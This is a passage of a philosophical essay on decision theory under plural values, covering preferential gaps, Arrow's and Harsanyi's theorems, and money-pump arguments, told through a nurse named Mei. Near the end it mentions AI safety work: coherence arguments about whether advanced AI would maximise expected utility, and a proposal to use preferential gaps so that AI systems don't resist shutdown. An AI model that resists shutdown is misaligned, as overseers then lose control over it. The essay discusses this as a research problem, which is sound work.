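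Richard Jeffrey proposed the weaker requirement that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without breaking the other axioms. Mei meets this requirement because an option that wins under the unanimity rule also gets a higher total under any positive weights, so such weights preserve her existing preferences and fill in the rest. Since many sets of weights do this, decision theorists can describe her with a set of utility functions and say that she prefers X to Y only when X has higher utility under all of them.

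### Does pluralism rule out a utility function?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper on how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, argues from Berlin's pluralism that no consistent utility function can represent those values completely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure.
2. A utility function gives every state of the world a number, and so puts all states in one order.
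3. If values have no common measure, no such order exists.
4. So no utility function can represent them.

Berlin's pluralism supports line 1, but line 3 doesn't follow from it. Each of Mei's two sets of weights ranks her options without showing that filial duty and honesty are amounts of the same thing. To reach line 4, Spizzirri needs the further premise that completeness fails, meaning that some options remain unranked. Raz's account of the two careers would support this premise, but if the vagueness view is right, the careers don't show that any options are incomparable.

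Spizzirri objects to using weights on the grounds that no weights are correct, so any choice of them is arbitrary. That may be so, but arbitrary weights can still be consistent. If several sets of weights are equally defensible, there are too many consistent utility functions to choose from, which is a different problem from having none.

Spizzirri also considers an agent that leaves its options partly unranked. Spizzirri thinks that when this agent has to choose, it must rely on hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or somebody else's judgement. The agent's values alone don't settle what it does. But if Sophie picks one child, we can't infer that she gives that child more weight, and an arbitrary choice between unranked options contradicts none of her preferences.

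Spizzirri's conclusion is correct in one sense. A utility function leaves out the reasons behind a ranking, so it never represents anyone's values completely, whether they hold one value or several. Mei's total of 6.2 for H, for example, doesn't record the lie or what she owes her colleagues afterwards.

### How finely to describe the options

People can also break transitivity by changing their standard from one comparison to the next. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you prefer car B to car A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is more beautiful. Larry Temkin has argued that preferences like these need not be transitive. Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option can't depend on what we compare it with. He says that if the comparison changes something that matters about the option, we should include that change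 in the description.

Broome's own example is about a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice would stay at home. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a circle. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. He really has four options, which he ranks like this:

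1. staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering

Redescribing the outcomes this way removes the circle of preferences, but anyone could use the same trick. The professor who paid the dean $60 might say that a full professorship means something different depending on which other contract is on the desk. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without limits on how we interpret outcomes, "the theory becomes empty".

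Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, raises this problem for people who think any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the agent's other preferences. They can't object to Maurice's distinctions, so they can't object to anyone else's, and consistency no longer rules out any pattern of choices. Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. For example, avoiding cowardice might count as such a difference, but the position of a contract on a desk would not.

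Gustafsson similarly holds that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the bare fact that another trip was available. We can test Maurice's explanation by supposing that he climbed the same mountain last week, so that nobody, including Maurice, would think him a coward for staying at home. If he would now stay, his preferences are consistent, but if he would still rather go mountaineering, cowardice doesn't explain the circle and he is irrational.

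Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, credit James Dreier with noticing a weakness in Broome's principle. An outsider may think of a good reason for Maurice's choices that isn't Maurice's reason. Baccelli and Mongin prefer to ask which outcomes the agent actually distinguishes, though they admit this can be hard to find out. They also complain that redescription often saves an axiom only by making it inapplicable to the case.

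On Broome's principle, we have to decide which values are reasonable before we can tell whether someone with values from several traditions has consistent preferences. Suppose Mei's father would be equally comfortable with a hired nurse. If only total benefit matters, "Mei looks after him" and "the nurse looks after him" are the same outcome, other things being equal, and rationality requires Mei to be indifferent. If filial duty matters too, they are different outcomes and she may prefer one.

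### Sen's cake

The economist Amartya Sen reached a related conclusion. Suppose a guest is offered three slices of cake and takes the middle-sized one, but would have taken the smallest if the largest had not been on the plate. This violates a basic condition of consistent choice, that someone who chooses an option from a larger set should also choose it from a smaller set that contains it. But the guest is just being polite by never taking the largest slice.

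In Sen's other example, an acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If the acquaintance had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have stayed at home, because you would have learned something about your host from the extra option.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices are consistent for someone who wants to be polite but would make no sense for someone who only wants as much cake as possible. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees that we have to look at people's motives but denies that this counts against the standard theory. The two positions are closer than they seem, since a defender of the theory can include the guest's manners in the description of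 the options.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura describe the guest more neatly, in an account that Baccelli and Mongin discuss. A norm first rules out some options, and the agent then chooses among the rest. When there are three slices on the plate, politeness rules out the largest, and the guest takes the larger of the other two. When there are only two, politeness rules out the larger, so the guest takes the smaller.

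Mei could combine a rule from one tradition with a ranking from another in the same way. If she refuses to lie, she rules out H and can choose R over K because it does more good. If the relief post then became unavailable, she would keep her contract, even though nursing her father would do more good. That choice makes sense given her refusal to hand in a false certificate, though it would seem like a mistake to someone who thought she cared only about total benefit.

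## Combining several moral rankings in one head

Mei can use one value to rule out options and another to rank the rest, but then the first value has a special role. If she wants to treat her three values as equals, she could prefer one option to another whenever most of her values rank it higher. For this she needs only the order of the options in each row of her table, not the scores:

| Value | First | Second | Third |
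|---|---|---|---|
| Filial duty | H | K | R |
| Honesty and promises | K | R | H |
| Total benefit | R | H | K |

H ranks above K on filial duty and total benefit, K ranks above R on filial duty and honesty, and R ranks above H on honesty and total benefit. Each value alone gives a consistent order, but following the majority of values produces a cycle. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters.

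Mei's choice now depends on the order in which she compares her options, because the one she leaves until last always wins. If she starts with H and K, H wins but then loses to R, so she ends up with R. If she starts with K and R, she ends up with H, and if she starts with R and H, she ends up with K. This is a defect even if nobody tries to exploit her circle with a money pump.

Maurice's circular preferences about Rome and mountaineering disappeared when he described his options in more detail, because staying at home meant something different in each comparison. Mei can't use that defence, because H scores 10, 0 and 4 whether she compares it with K or with R. Her circle comes from counting by majority rule, which, as Muñoz points out in *Sources of Transitivity*, can produce circles even if the value of each option never changes.

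Majority counting also leaves out how much better one option is than another. Muñoz imagines judging philosophers on depth, elegance and funniness. Dina scores 10 for depth and Fumi scores 0, but Fumi scores one point higher on each of the other two, so Fumi ranks higher by majority.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't reliably prevent circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), consider someone who prefers one option to another if it is better in at least eleven respects out of twelve. Even under this rule, twelve options are enough for a circle. One arises if the twelve rankings list the options in the same rotation, each starting one place further along than the last.

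### May's marriage experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such circles in individuals. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported a study in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
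| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The students saw two candidates at a time and had to pick one. Each candidate beat one rival on two of the three criteria, with x beating y, y beating z, and z beating x. Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, made circular choices.

Chance alone could produce about that many circles. A student who tossed a coin for each pair would choose in a circle one time in four, so we would expect 15 or 16 circles among 62 such students. But half of those would run the other way, with y over x, z over y and x over z. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that all 17 students followed the direction that majority rule predicts. If the direction were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 131,072, so these students were probably doing something like counting criteria.

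The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a circle, and 21 of them ranked them from most to least intelligent. May concluded that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. The study doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since most of the students had preferences that a utility function could represent. The study was also informal, and the choices were hypothetical. *Transitive Mate Preferences* later reported an experiment in which transitive models fitted people's repeated choices between partners better than intransitive ones did.

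### Arrow's theorem

Mei might hope that some other way of combining rankings would work better than majority rule. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every method breaks at least one of a short list of conditions. The conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) concern voters, but we can restate them for Mei's values:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
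| Unrestricted domain | The method works however each value ranks the options |
| Social ordering | The overall ranking is complete and transitive, though it may contain ties |
| Weak Pareto | If every value ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no value whose strict preferences always prevail, however the others rank the options |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how each value ranks X and Y |

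If there are at least three options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority rule breaks only the second.

Mei's rankings show how the proof works. Any ordering of H, K and R without ties must go against at least one of the three majorities. Suppose the method puts H above R, as only filial duty does. By independence, it must then put H above R whenever filial duty does and the other two values rank R above H, regardless of where each value ranks K.

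Now suppose filial duty ranks H first, R second and K third, while the other two values both put R first. H comes above R overall, for the reason just given, and R comes above K because all three values rank it there. So H comes above K, even if both of the other values rank K above H. By independence again, filial duty prevails on H and K however the other values rank them. The same reasoning extends to the remaining pairs, so filial duty is a dictator. If the ordering had gone against a different majority, a different value would have been the dictator, and a similar argument deals with ties.

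### Are values like voters?

Several writers have applied the theorem to individuals. May used it to argue that we should expect circular preferences when a person's criteria conflict. Roff's *Irrational individuals and collective intransitivity* (1977) gives minimal conditions under which anyone risks circular preferences, however they combine their criteria. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause wrote a 1986 essay on the theorem and Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. In 1991 Gregory Kavka argued that a person with conflicting criteria can face much the same problems as a group making a collective choice.

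Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values. A voter who prefers cherries to apples could have preferred apples, but a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, because the value of an option depends on its other features. As long as the facts about H, K and R stay the same, honesty must rank them the same way. It therefore makes no sense to demand a method that works for every conceivable ranking. In the second step of the proof, we imagined honesty ranking R above K, although R breaks a contract and K keeps it. On Hurley's view this is impossible, so the proof can't continue.

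One reply is that Mei will face other decisions, in which honesty may rank the options in any order. But unrestricted domain concerns different rankings of the same options. To extend the proof to different options, we would have to strengthen independence so that Mei must treat two decisions alike whenever each of her values ranks the options the same way in both. That would be unreasonable, because the rankings could be the same whether her father's life or only his lunch is at stake.

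Another reply is that the method should work for people with different values. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) gives this as one reason for keeping the condition when asking how people in general form preferences. But Mei only needs a method that works for her own values.

Hurley's objection therefore defeats the claim that Arrow's theorem prevents Mei from combining her values. But it doesn't resolve the majority circle, which requires only the rankings she actually has.

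### What Mei can give up

Even if we accept unrestricted domain, some of Arrow's other conditions are less compelling for values than for voters, and Mei can avoid the impossibility by rejecting one of them:

| Method | Result for Mei | Condition it breaks | What she has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for honesty | K, then R, then H | Non-dictatorship | An order of importance |
| Majority, with honesty deciding if there is a circle | K | Independence | A tie-breaker |
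| Weighted sum | Depends on the weights | Independence | Scores and weights |
| Unanimity rule | No ranking | Social ordering | Nothing beyond the rankings |

Non-dictatorship is a reasonable condition for someone who wants honesty, filial duty and total benefit all to count. If Mei always puts honesty first, the other two matter only when her options are equally honest, so they have little effect on her life. She wrongs nobody by doing this, whereas a dictator in a society is objectionable because the other citizens have a claim to be heard.

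She might give honesty a less strict priority by ignoring small differences in it, but this can make her ranking circular again. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss Tversky's example of an employer who prefers the more intelligent of two candidates unless their IQ scores differ by less than three points, and then prefers the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates score 115, 117 and 119 and have seven, three and no years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because of intelligence.

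Majority rule with a tie-breaker has a different drawback. With all three options available, the majority preferences form a circle, so Mei uses honesty to break the tie and chooses K. If the relief post then becomes unavailable, H beats K by two values to one and she switches to H, although she wasn't going to take the relief post anyway. The guest who wouldn't take the largest slice of cake also let an unchosen option affect the choice, but did so out of politeness, whereas Mei's only reason would be her procedure.

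To count, Mei must also decide how many values she has. Voters are separate people, but she could easily split "honesty and promises" in two. H involves a lie and a broken promise, R only a broken promise, and K neither. With four values instead of three, H and K tie at two each and no option beats K any more, even though only the number of rows in her table has changed.

Weighted sums break independence because they use the sizes of the differences between options, which rankings don't record. Arrow excluded this information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But Mei is one person, so she may be better placed to judge that a trivial lie matters less than a serious neglect of her father. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) also recommends giving up independence, in response to a related impossibility in a theory of how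 to compare different people's well-being.

But Sen showed that even if we know the size of the differences within each row, an impossibility remains unless we can also compare them across rows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cruder comparison is sometimes enough. If voters grade each option as, say, excellent, acceptable or poor, we can rank the options by their middle grades, and this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades. Mei's middle scores are 4 for H, 6 for K and 4 for R, so K comes first. The grades must mean the same thing in every row, but Mei doesn't have to say how much better "excellent" is than "acceptable". Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading.

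The unanimity rule gives up completeness, but a result proved by Allan Gibbard makes this easier to accept. He kept Arrow's other conditions but required only strict preferences to be transitive, and found that every remaining method gives power to a group of "oligarchs". The overall ranking follows them when they all agree, and each can veto a strict preference. This would be a bad constitution for a country, because a single oligarch could block any reform. It is more attractive for one person, because if all of Mei's values are oligarchs, she never prefers an option that any of them ranks lower.

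### When a value is silent

The unanimity rule gives transitive preferences if each value ranks every pair of options or counts them as equal. But values from different traditions often don't compare a pair at all, and Binder shows that the rule can then produce circular preferences too.

Suppose you are choosing an evening out and care about the performance and the company. You can compare two concerts or two plays, but not a concert with a play. You can compare two cousins or two colleagues, but not a cousin with a colleague:

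| Evening | Performance | Company |
|---|---|---|
| A | The slightly better concert | The slightly duller colleague |
| B | The slightly worse concert | The slightly livelier cousin |
| C | The slightly better play | The slightly duller cousin |
| D | The slightly worse play | The slightly livelier colleague |

A has a better concert than B, and you can't compare their company, so under the unanimity rule you should prefer A to B. By the same rule, you should prefer B to C because its cousins are better company, C to D because its play is better, and D to A because its colleagues are better company. These preferences form a cycle, even though you never overruled either value.

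Binder proves that this problem is general. If there are more than three options and the values may leave any pair unranked, no method can both avoid circular preferences and always follow a value when it is the only one that ranks a pair. A weaker requirement is that, for each pair, at least one value is followed when it is the only one that ranks that pair. But if the overall preferences must also be transitive, and extra support for an option can never count against it, one value determines all the overall preferences, including which pairs remain unranked.

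The unanimity rule can't produce circles if the values overlap enough. Binder's condition is that whenever one value ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above Z, some value ranks X above Z. The evenings fail this test because no value ranks A above C. If Mei can't be sure that her values pass it, she can use a stricter rule and prefer X to Y only if every value ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. A value that doesn't compare X and Y then blocks the preference. This rule always gives transitive preferences, but it leaves more pairs of options unranked.

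### Several utility functions at once

Expected utility theory can also describe an agent whose preferences have gaps. Aumann showed in 1962 that, without completeness, a utility function can still agree with all the agent's strict preferences. But the function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't, so we can't tell from it where the gaps are.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions instead of one. They proved that preferences between lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity if and only if there is a set *S* of utility functions such that:

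X ≿ Y exactly when EU*ᵤ*(X) ≥ EU*ᵤ*(Y) for every *u* in *S*

Here EU*ᵤ*(X) is the expected utility of X according to the function *u*. If X has higher expected utility according to some functions in *S* and Y has higher expected utility according to others, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y. If *S* contains only one function, there are no gaps and this reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

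For Mei, each row of the table can be one of the functions. This is the unanimity rule applied to lotteries, and it can rank more than one might expect. Take her option of resigning openly to nurse her father. She can't rank it against H, K or R. But she can compare it with a lottery that gives a 50 per cent chance of H, a 30 per cent chance of K and a 20 per cent chance of R:

| Option | Filial duty | Honesty and promises | Total benefit |
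|---|---|---|---|
| Resign openly | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| The lottery | 6.8 | 3.8 | 4 |

Resigning is better by two values and equal by the third, so she should prefer it to the lottery. To work this out, she had to know how differences within each row compare, but she didn't have to compare one row with another.

The set can also consist of weighted sums. If Mei can say only that filial duty deserves between a quarter and a half of the weight, the set contains one function for each weighting she accepts. A narrower range leaves fewer gaps in her ranking, so as she becomes clearer about what matters to her, she can move gradually from the unanimity rule towards a single weighted sum.

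### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an agent who wants no gaps at all has to go the whole way. His theorem was about combining the preferences of different people, but it applies equally to values. It has three premises:

1. Each value's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. The overall ranking respects unanimity. If every value is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the overall ranking, and if at least one value favours X and none favours Y, X comes out ahead.

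It follows that the overall ranking has a utility function of this form, with positive weights:

U(X) = *w*₁*u*₁(X) + *w*₂*u*₂(X) + *w*₃*u*₃(X)

We can see why by trying another formula. Suppose Mei judges each outcome by its lowest score, because she doesn't want to neglect any of her values completely. H and R both have a lowest score of 0, so a coin toss between them is also worth 0 to her. The toss has expected scores of 5, 2 and 7. A compromise certain to score 5, 2 and 7 would be worth 2, so she prefers it to the toss. But the two options are equally good by each of her values, so her overall ranking breaks the third premise.

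Her preference seems reasonable, since many people want a life in which they neglect nothing important. Someone who accepts the theorem can reply that balance is a fourth value, which favours the compromise, so her values were not unanimous. That makes her preference consistent with the theorem, but if she can add a value whenever a sum doesn't match her preference, the theorem doesn't rule out much.

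The first premise is also hard to satisfy. An absolute rule against lying violates continuity, so a strict Kantian's second row wouldn't qualify. Even a more flexible value may not determine how a 10 per cent risk of neglecting one's father compares with a 20 per cent risk of visiting him too seldom.

Harsanyi's argument uses only the rankings Mei actually has, so Hurley's objection doesn't affect it. The argument avoids Arrow's result because rankings of lotteries show how strongly each value favours an option. But these rankings don't put different values on a common scale, and neither does Harsanyi's theorem. If Mei doubles every filial score and halves the filial weight, her preferences stay the same.

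Nor does it say what the weights should be. It can only recover them from overall judgements she has already made. Suppose she is indifferent between K and a coin toss between H and R. Writing *f*, *h* and *b* for the weights of filial duty, honesty and total benefit, we get:

6*f* + 10*h* = 5*f* + 2*h* + 7*b*, and so *f* + 8*h* = 7*b*

Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 fit this equation, but so do many others. One more suitable judgement of indifference would determine all three. If Mei has no such judgements because she can't compare H with R, the theorem can't determine her weights.

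### Borrowing from moral uncertainty

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have developed several methods for choosing between options that moral theories rank differently. The simplest is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To calculate this, the agent multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds the results. This is the same arithmetic as Mei's weighted sum, with credences in place of weights.

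That method requires a common scale. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues propose a version of the Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns points for every option below it. If Mei's three values count equally, her options tie, with two points for each first place and one for each second. If she then hears of another relief post that is slightly worse than R by all three values, a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one. Adding the new post makes R the winner with 6 points, ahead of K with 5, H with 4 and the new post with 3, even though the new post is worse than R by every value.

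For theories with interval scales but no common unit, they propose stretching or shrinking each theory's scores until all have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The three rows in Mei's table already have the same variance, so K still wins with equal weights. Doubling the scores in the filial row would no longer change the result, because the method would halve them again. This is a principled way to give each value equal influence, but Mei may want some values to count more than others.

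Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a bargaining approach, which models the theories as negotiators. In one standard version, the agent chooses the option with the largest product of gains over a fallback. If the fallback is a score of 0 on every value, H, K and R all get 0, because each scores 0 on one value. Resigning openly gets 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 and beats all three. But if Mei's fallback is her current contract, no option improves on it by all three values, so she stays in it. The result depends heavily on the fallback, and it is hard to say which fallback is right for values in a single mind.

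Mei can use all these methods if she replaces credences with degrees of importance, but those degrees are hard to find. Evidence and argument can change someone's credences. Mei, however, doesn't doubt any of her values, so she can't learn how much each one weighs by becoming more confident in them. The methods also have a different purpose for her. An uncertain person is hedging against a mistake, and if she learned which theory was true, she could ignore the others. Mei has no such discovery to wait for, and any value she overrides will still matter to her.

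The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009, may be the most useful approach for Mei. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Before they vote, the delegates make deals, giving way on issues that matter little to their theory in return for support on those that matter a lot. Mei could give her values seats according to their importance and have the delegates consider plans instead of single acts. She might then act on her values in turn rather than all at once, by resigning openly, nursing her father through his illness and taking a relief post the following year. No formula determines exactly which deals the delegates would make, and the plan depends on another post being available.

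## Can cyclic or incomplete preferences be exploited?

To act on her values in turn, Mei would have to make a series of choices, and a series can end badly even when each step looks sensible. Decision theorists study this danger with money pumps, like the one the dean used on the new professor. There are good money pumps against circular preferences. Whether there are any against preferential gaps, which Mei has if she refuses to weigh her values against each other, is much more controversial.

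### Why foresight defeats the simple pump

The professor paid $60 to go from the full professorship (A) to the assistant professorship (C), then to the associate professorship (B) and back to A, without ever thinking about what the dean would offer next.

Suppose the dean announces all three exchanges in advance and will stop at the first refusal. The professor can now use backward induction, which means working out what they would do at the last step and reasoning back from there:

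1. At the last exchange, the professor would pay to get from B back to A.
2. So accepting the second exchange would lead to A with $60 gone, while refusing it would leave C with $20 gone. The professor prefers C and would refuse.
3. So accepting the first exchange leads to C with $20 gone, while refusing it leaves A. The professor prefers C and accepts.

The professor ends up paying $20 for a contract they like better than the original, which is an ordinary purchase. The $60 loss depended on the professor not knowing the dean's plan, so it shows very little about the professor's preferences.

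The dean could repeat any offer that the professor turns down. *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that relies on such persistence and that foresight can't stop. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that the agent has to assume they would go on choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. Having just chosen irrationally, the agent would have less reason to trust their future choices.

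### Paying in advance

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own pump avoids this problem. In the version that *Money-Pump Arguments* develops as the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for the money first. The professor holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

A professor who refused all three offers would keep A for free. But this professor prefers C to A, so they would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying $20 for A. The professor prefers the latter, and so pays $20 for a contract they already had.

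Here backward induction always recommends a choice that ends the bargaining. The professor needs to trust their own judgement only at points they could reach without making a mistake. If a penny more or less never changes the professor's preferences, the dean can add earlier rounds with slightly higher fees until the professor pays more than $1,000,000.

One might object that the professor did nothing wrong by paying, since they couldn't make their later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the professor's preferences. He blames the preferences, because they are why the professor can't count on refusing later.

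### What this means for majority circles

If Mei prefers whichever option more of her values favour, she prefers H to K, K to R, and R to H. Suppose she has already arranged H. Let H− be the same arrangement after she has paid a £200 fee from the money for her father's care, which lowers its score for filial duty from 10 to 9.

An agency offers to leave her alone for £200 (H−). If she refuses, it will offer to get her contract back (K), and if she refuses that too, it will offer her the relief post (R). At the last step she would take R over H, so the second step is a choice between K and R, and she would take K. Her first choice is therefore between H− and K. H− is better than K for both filial duty and total benefit, so she pays £200 to keep what she had.

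Her tie-breaker of letting honesty decide when the majorities form a circle doesn't help, because every choice in this pump is between two options. The pump works for circles of any length, including the circle of four evenings out.

Nobody is likely to make Mei such offers. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether people are rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to face. A more serious defence is resolute choice, in which the agent adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute Mei could decide to refuse every offer and keep H for free. But she would then have to turn down R at the last step even though she prefers it to H. If she is willing to do that, it's hard to see in what sense she prefers R.

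The money pump therefore gives Mei a good reason to stop choosing whichever option most of her three values favor. She doesn't need to drop any of the values to avoid the pump, because ranking options by a weighted sum of them produces no cycle.

### Paying to undo a choice

Under the unanimity rule, Mei has a preferential gap between H and R. She also has one between H− and R, because losing £200 doesn't change which values favour which option. But she prefers H to H−, because H− is worse for her father and better in no respect.

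Suppose Mei has leave starting on Monday. She can keep it (H), or cancel it to attend a briefing for relief workers. After the briefing she can take the relief post (R), or rebook her leave for a £200 fee (H−). She knows all this from the start.

Going to the briefing seems permissible, since it can lead to R and she doesn't prefer H to R. Booking her leave again also seems permissible, since she doesn't prefer R to H−. But if she does both, she ends up with H− when she could have had H. Gustafsson calls this pattern the Single-Souring Money Pump. It can happen without anyone exploiting Mei. People do much the same when they cancel a hotel room, can't settle on another, and pay more to get the first one back.

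Mei's preferences permit the loss but don't force it on her. She could avoid it by keeping her leave or by going abroad after the briefing. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit someone, because the exploiter may end up just swapping R for H. He uses the example as a step towards a pump that does force a loss.

### The four premises

Gustafsson argues from four premises, which in plain words are:

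1. Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
2. Rational decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
3. Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
4. Independence from future choices: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

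Unexploitability implies that it would be irrational for Mei to go to the briefing and then book her leave again. If there is nothing wrong with her gaps, decomposition implies that one of the two choices was irrational. Separability rules out the later one, because H is no longer available and she doesn't prefer R to H−. So going to the briefing was irrational, and independence from future choices implies that this is true even if she goes on to take the relief post.

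The general lesson is a rule of precaution. If a path could lead you to a worse version of something you can have now, and can't lead you to anything you prefer to it, don't take that path. Mei can follow this rule by keeping her leave, and she then avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump. But the rule lets Gustafsson build another pump, the Precaution Money Pump. Mei starts with H and gets up to four offers, which stop when she accepts one:

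| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H−: she keeps H but pays £200 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | H−−: she keeps H but pays £400 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | R | Offer 4 |
| 4 | R−: a slightly worse relief post | She keeps H for free |

At the fourth offer she may choose either option, because she has a gap between H and R−. Refusing the third offer could leave her with R−, which is worse than R, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to R. So by the rule of precaution she should accept R. At the second offer she would then be choosing between H−− and R, and may choose either. Refusing the first offer could leave her with H−−, which is worse than H−, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to H−. So she should pay the £200, although she could have kept H for free by refusing all four offers.

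Mei's reasoning seems odd, because she can see from the start that she could keep refusing. We have to look at the argument's premises to judge whether the oddity lies in her preferences or in the argument.

Unexploitability is hard to deny. Keeping an option open might be worth £200 to Mei if she expected to learn something at the briefing, but the premise covers only cases where she knows everything in advance. H− is worse than H by her own unanimity rule.

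Gustafsson defends decomposition by pointing out that people can act only at particular moments. If each choice in a series was permissible when Mei made it, a ban on the whole series could not have guided her at any moment. One objection is that a series can be wrong even when each choice in it is permissible. Mei's two ferry trips each carried an acceptable risk, but together they exceeded her limit. Even in this case, it is natural to say that once she has made one trip, she may no longer make the other. Her earlier choice then affects what she may do later, which contradicts separability.

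Most of the disagreement is therefore about separability. Gustafsson would say that after the briefing the free leave is a sunk cost, and that Mei should consider only the options she still has. A gambler who keeps betting to win back lost money does make a mistake of this kind, because he ignores his present preference for stopping. But Mei has no preference between R and H−, so something else has to decide, and her having just turned down H seems at least as good a basis as a coin toss.

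Rejecting separability has a drawback. Suppose another nurse has the same values as Mei but never had a right to free leave, and now has to choose between R and H−. She may take either. If Mei may take only R, then two people with the same values and the same options have different permissions. This is a little strange, but Mei loses nothing she cares about, since R is still open to her and she doesn't prefer H− to it.

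Independence from future choices is plausible on its own. What Mei does next week can't make this week's decision irrational, though what she expects to do next week might. But combined with the other premises, it implies that she shouldn't go to the briefing even if she is certain she will take the relief post afterwards. She could have accepted the post if someone had offered it to her directly, so it's hard to see what is wrong with reaching it in two steps. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling and attributes it to separability.

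Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Both kinds of argument assume separability, which rules out taking past choices into account. Separability is harder to reject in the cyclic case, because the agent then has to choose a less preferred option. An agent with incomplete preferences can take past choices into account without ever acting against a preference.

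### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy of this kind, under which you never choose an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. After the briefing, the policy rules out H−, because Mei has turned down H. It also protects her from the Precaution Money Pump. Once she has refused H−, she can't accept H−−, and once she has refused R, she can't accept R−. She ends up with either H or R and pays nothing.

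Thornley argues that the policy never makes people act against their preferences if their preferences are transitive and they plan ahead knowing all the offers. Suppose that, after the briefing, the policy ruled out H− and left Mei only R, although she preferred H− to R. Since she prefers H to H−, she would also prefer H to R by transitivity. Everything she could get by going to the briefing would then be worse than H, so she wouldn't have gone.

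This debate grew partly out of research on AI safety. Some writers cited "coherence theorems", which were supposed to show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. These writers concluded that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. He would have to give up this idea if gaps always led to losses.

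Thornley replied that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they apply to degrees of belief rather than to preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Anyone who wants to show that gaps lead to losses therefore needs further premises like Gustafsson's.

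This means that someone can reject one of those premises without making a mathematical mistake. It doesn't refute Gustafsson, who argues for the premises and doesn't present his conclusion as a theorem. It also affects the other axioms, because his pumps for full transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences have no gaps, although his pump against circular preferences does not.

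### Trading only for improvements

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once suggested a simpler way for an agent with gaps to stay safe, which is to exchange what it has only for something it strictly prefers. Mei would then keep her leave, because she doesn't prefer R to H. But this rule can make people miss improvements. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the problem with an example about two friends who share a pizza and accept a different topping only if both of them like it better:

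| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
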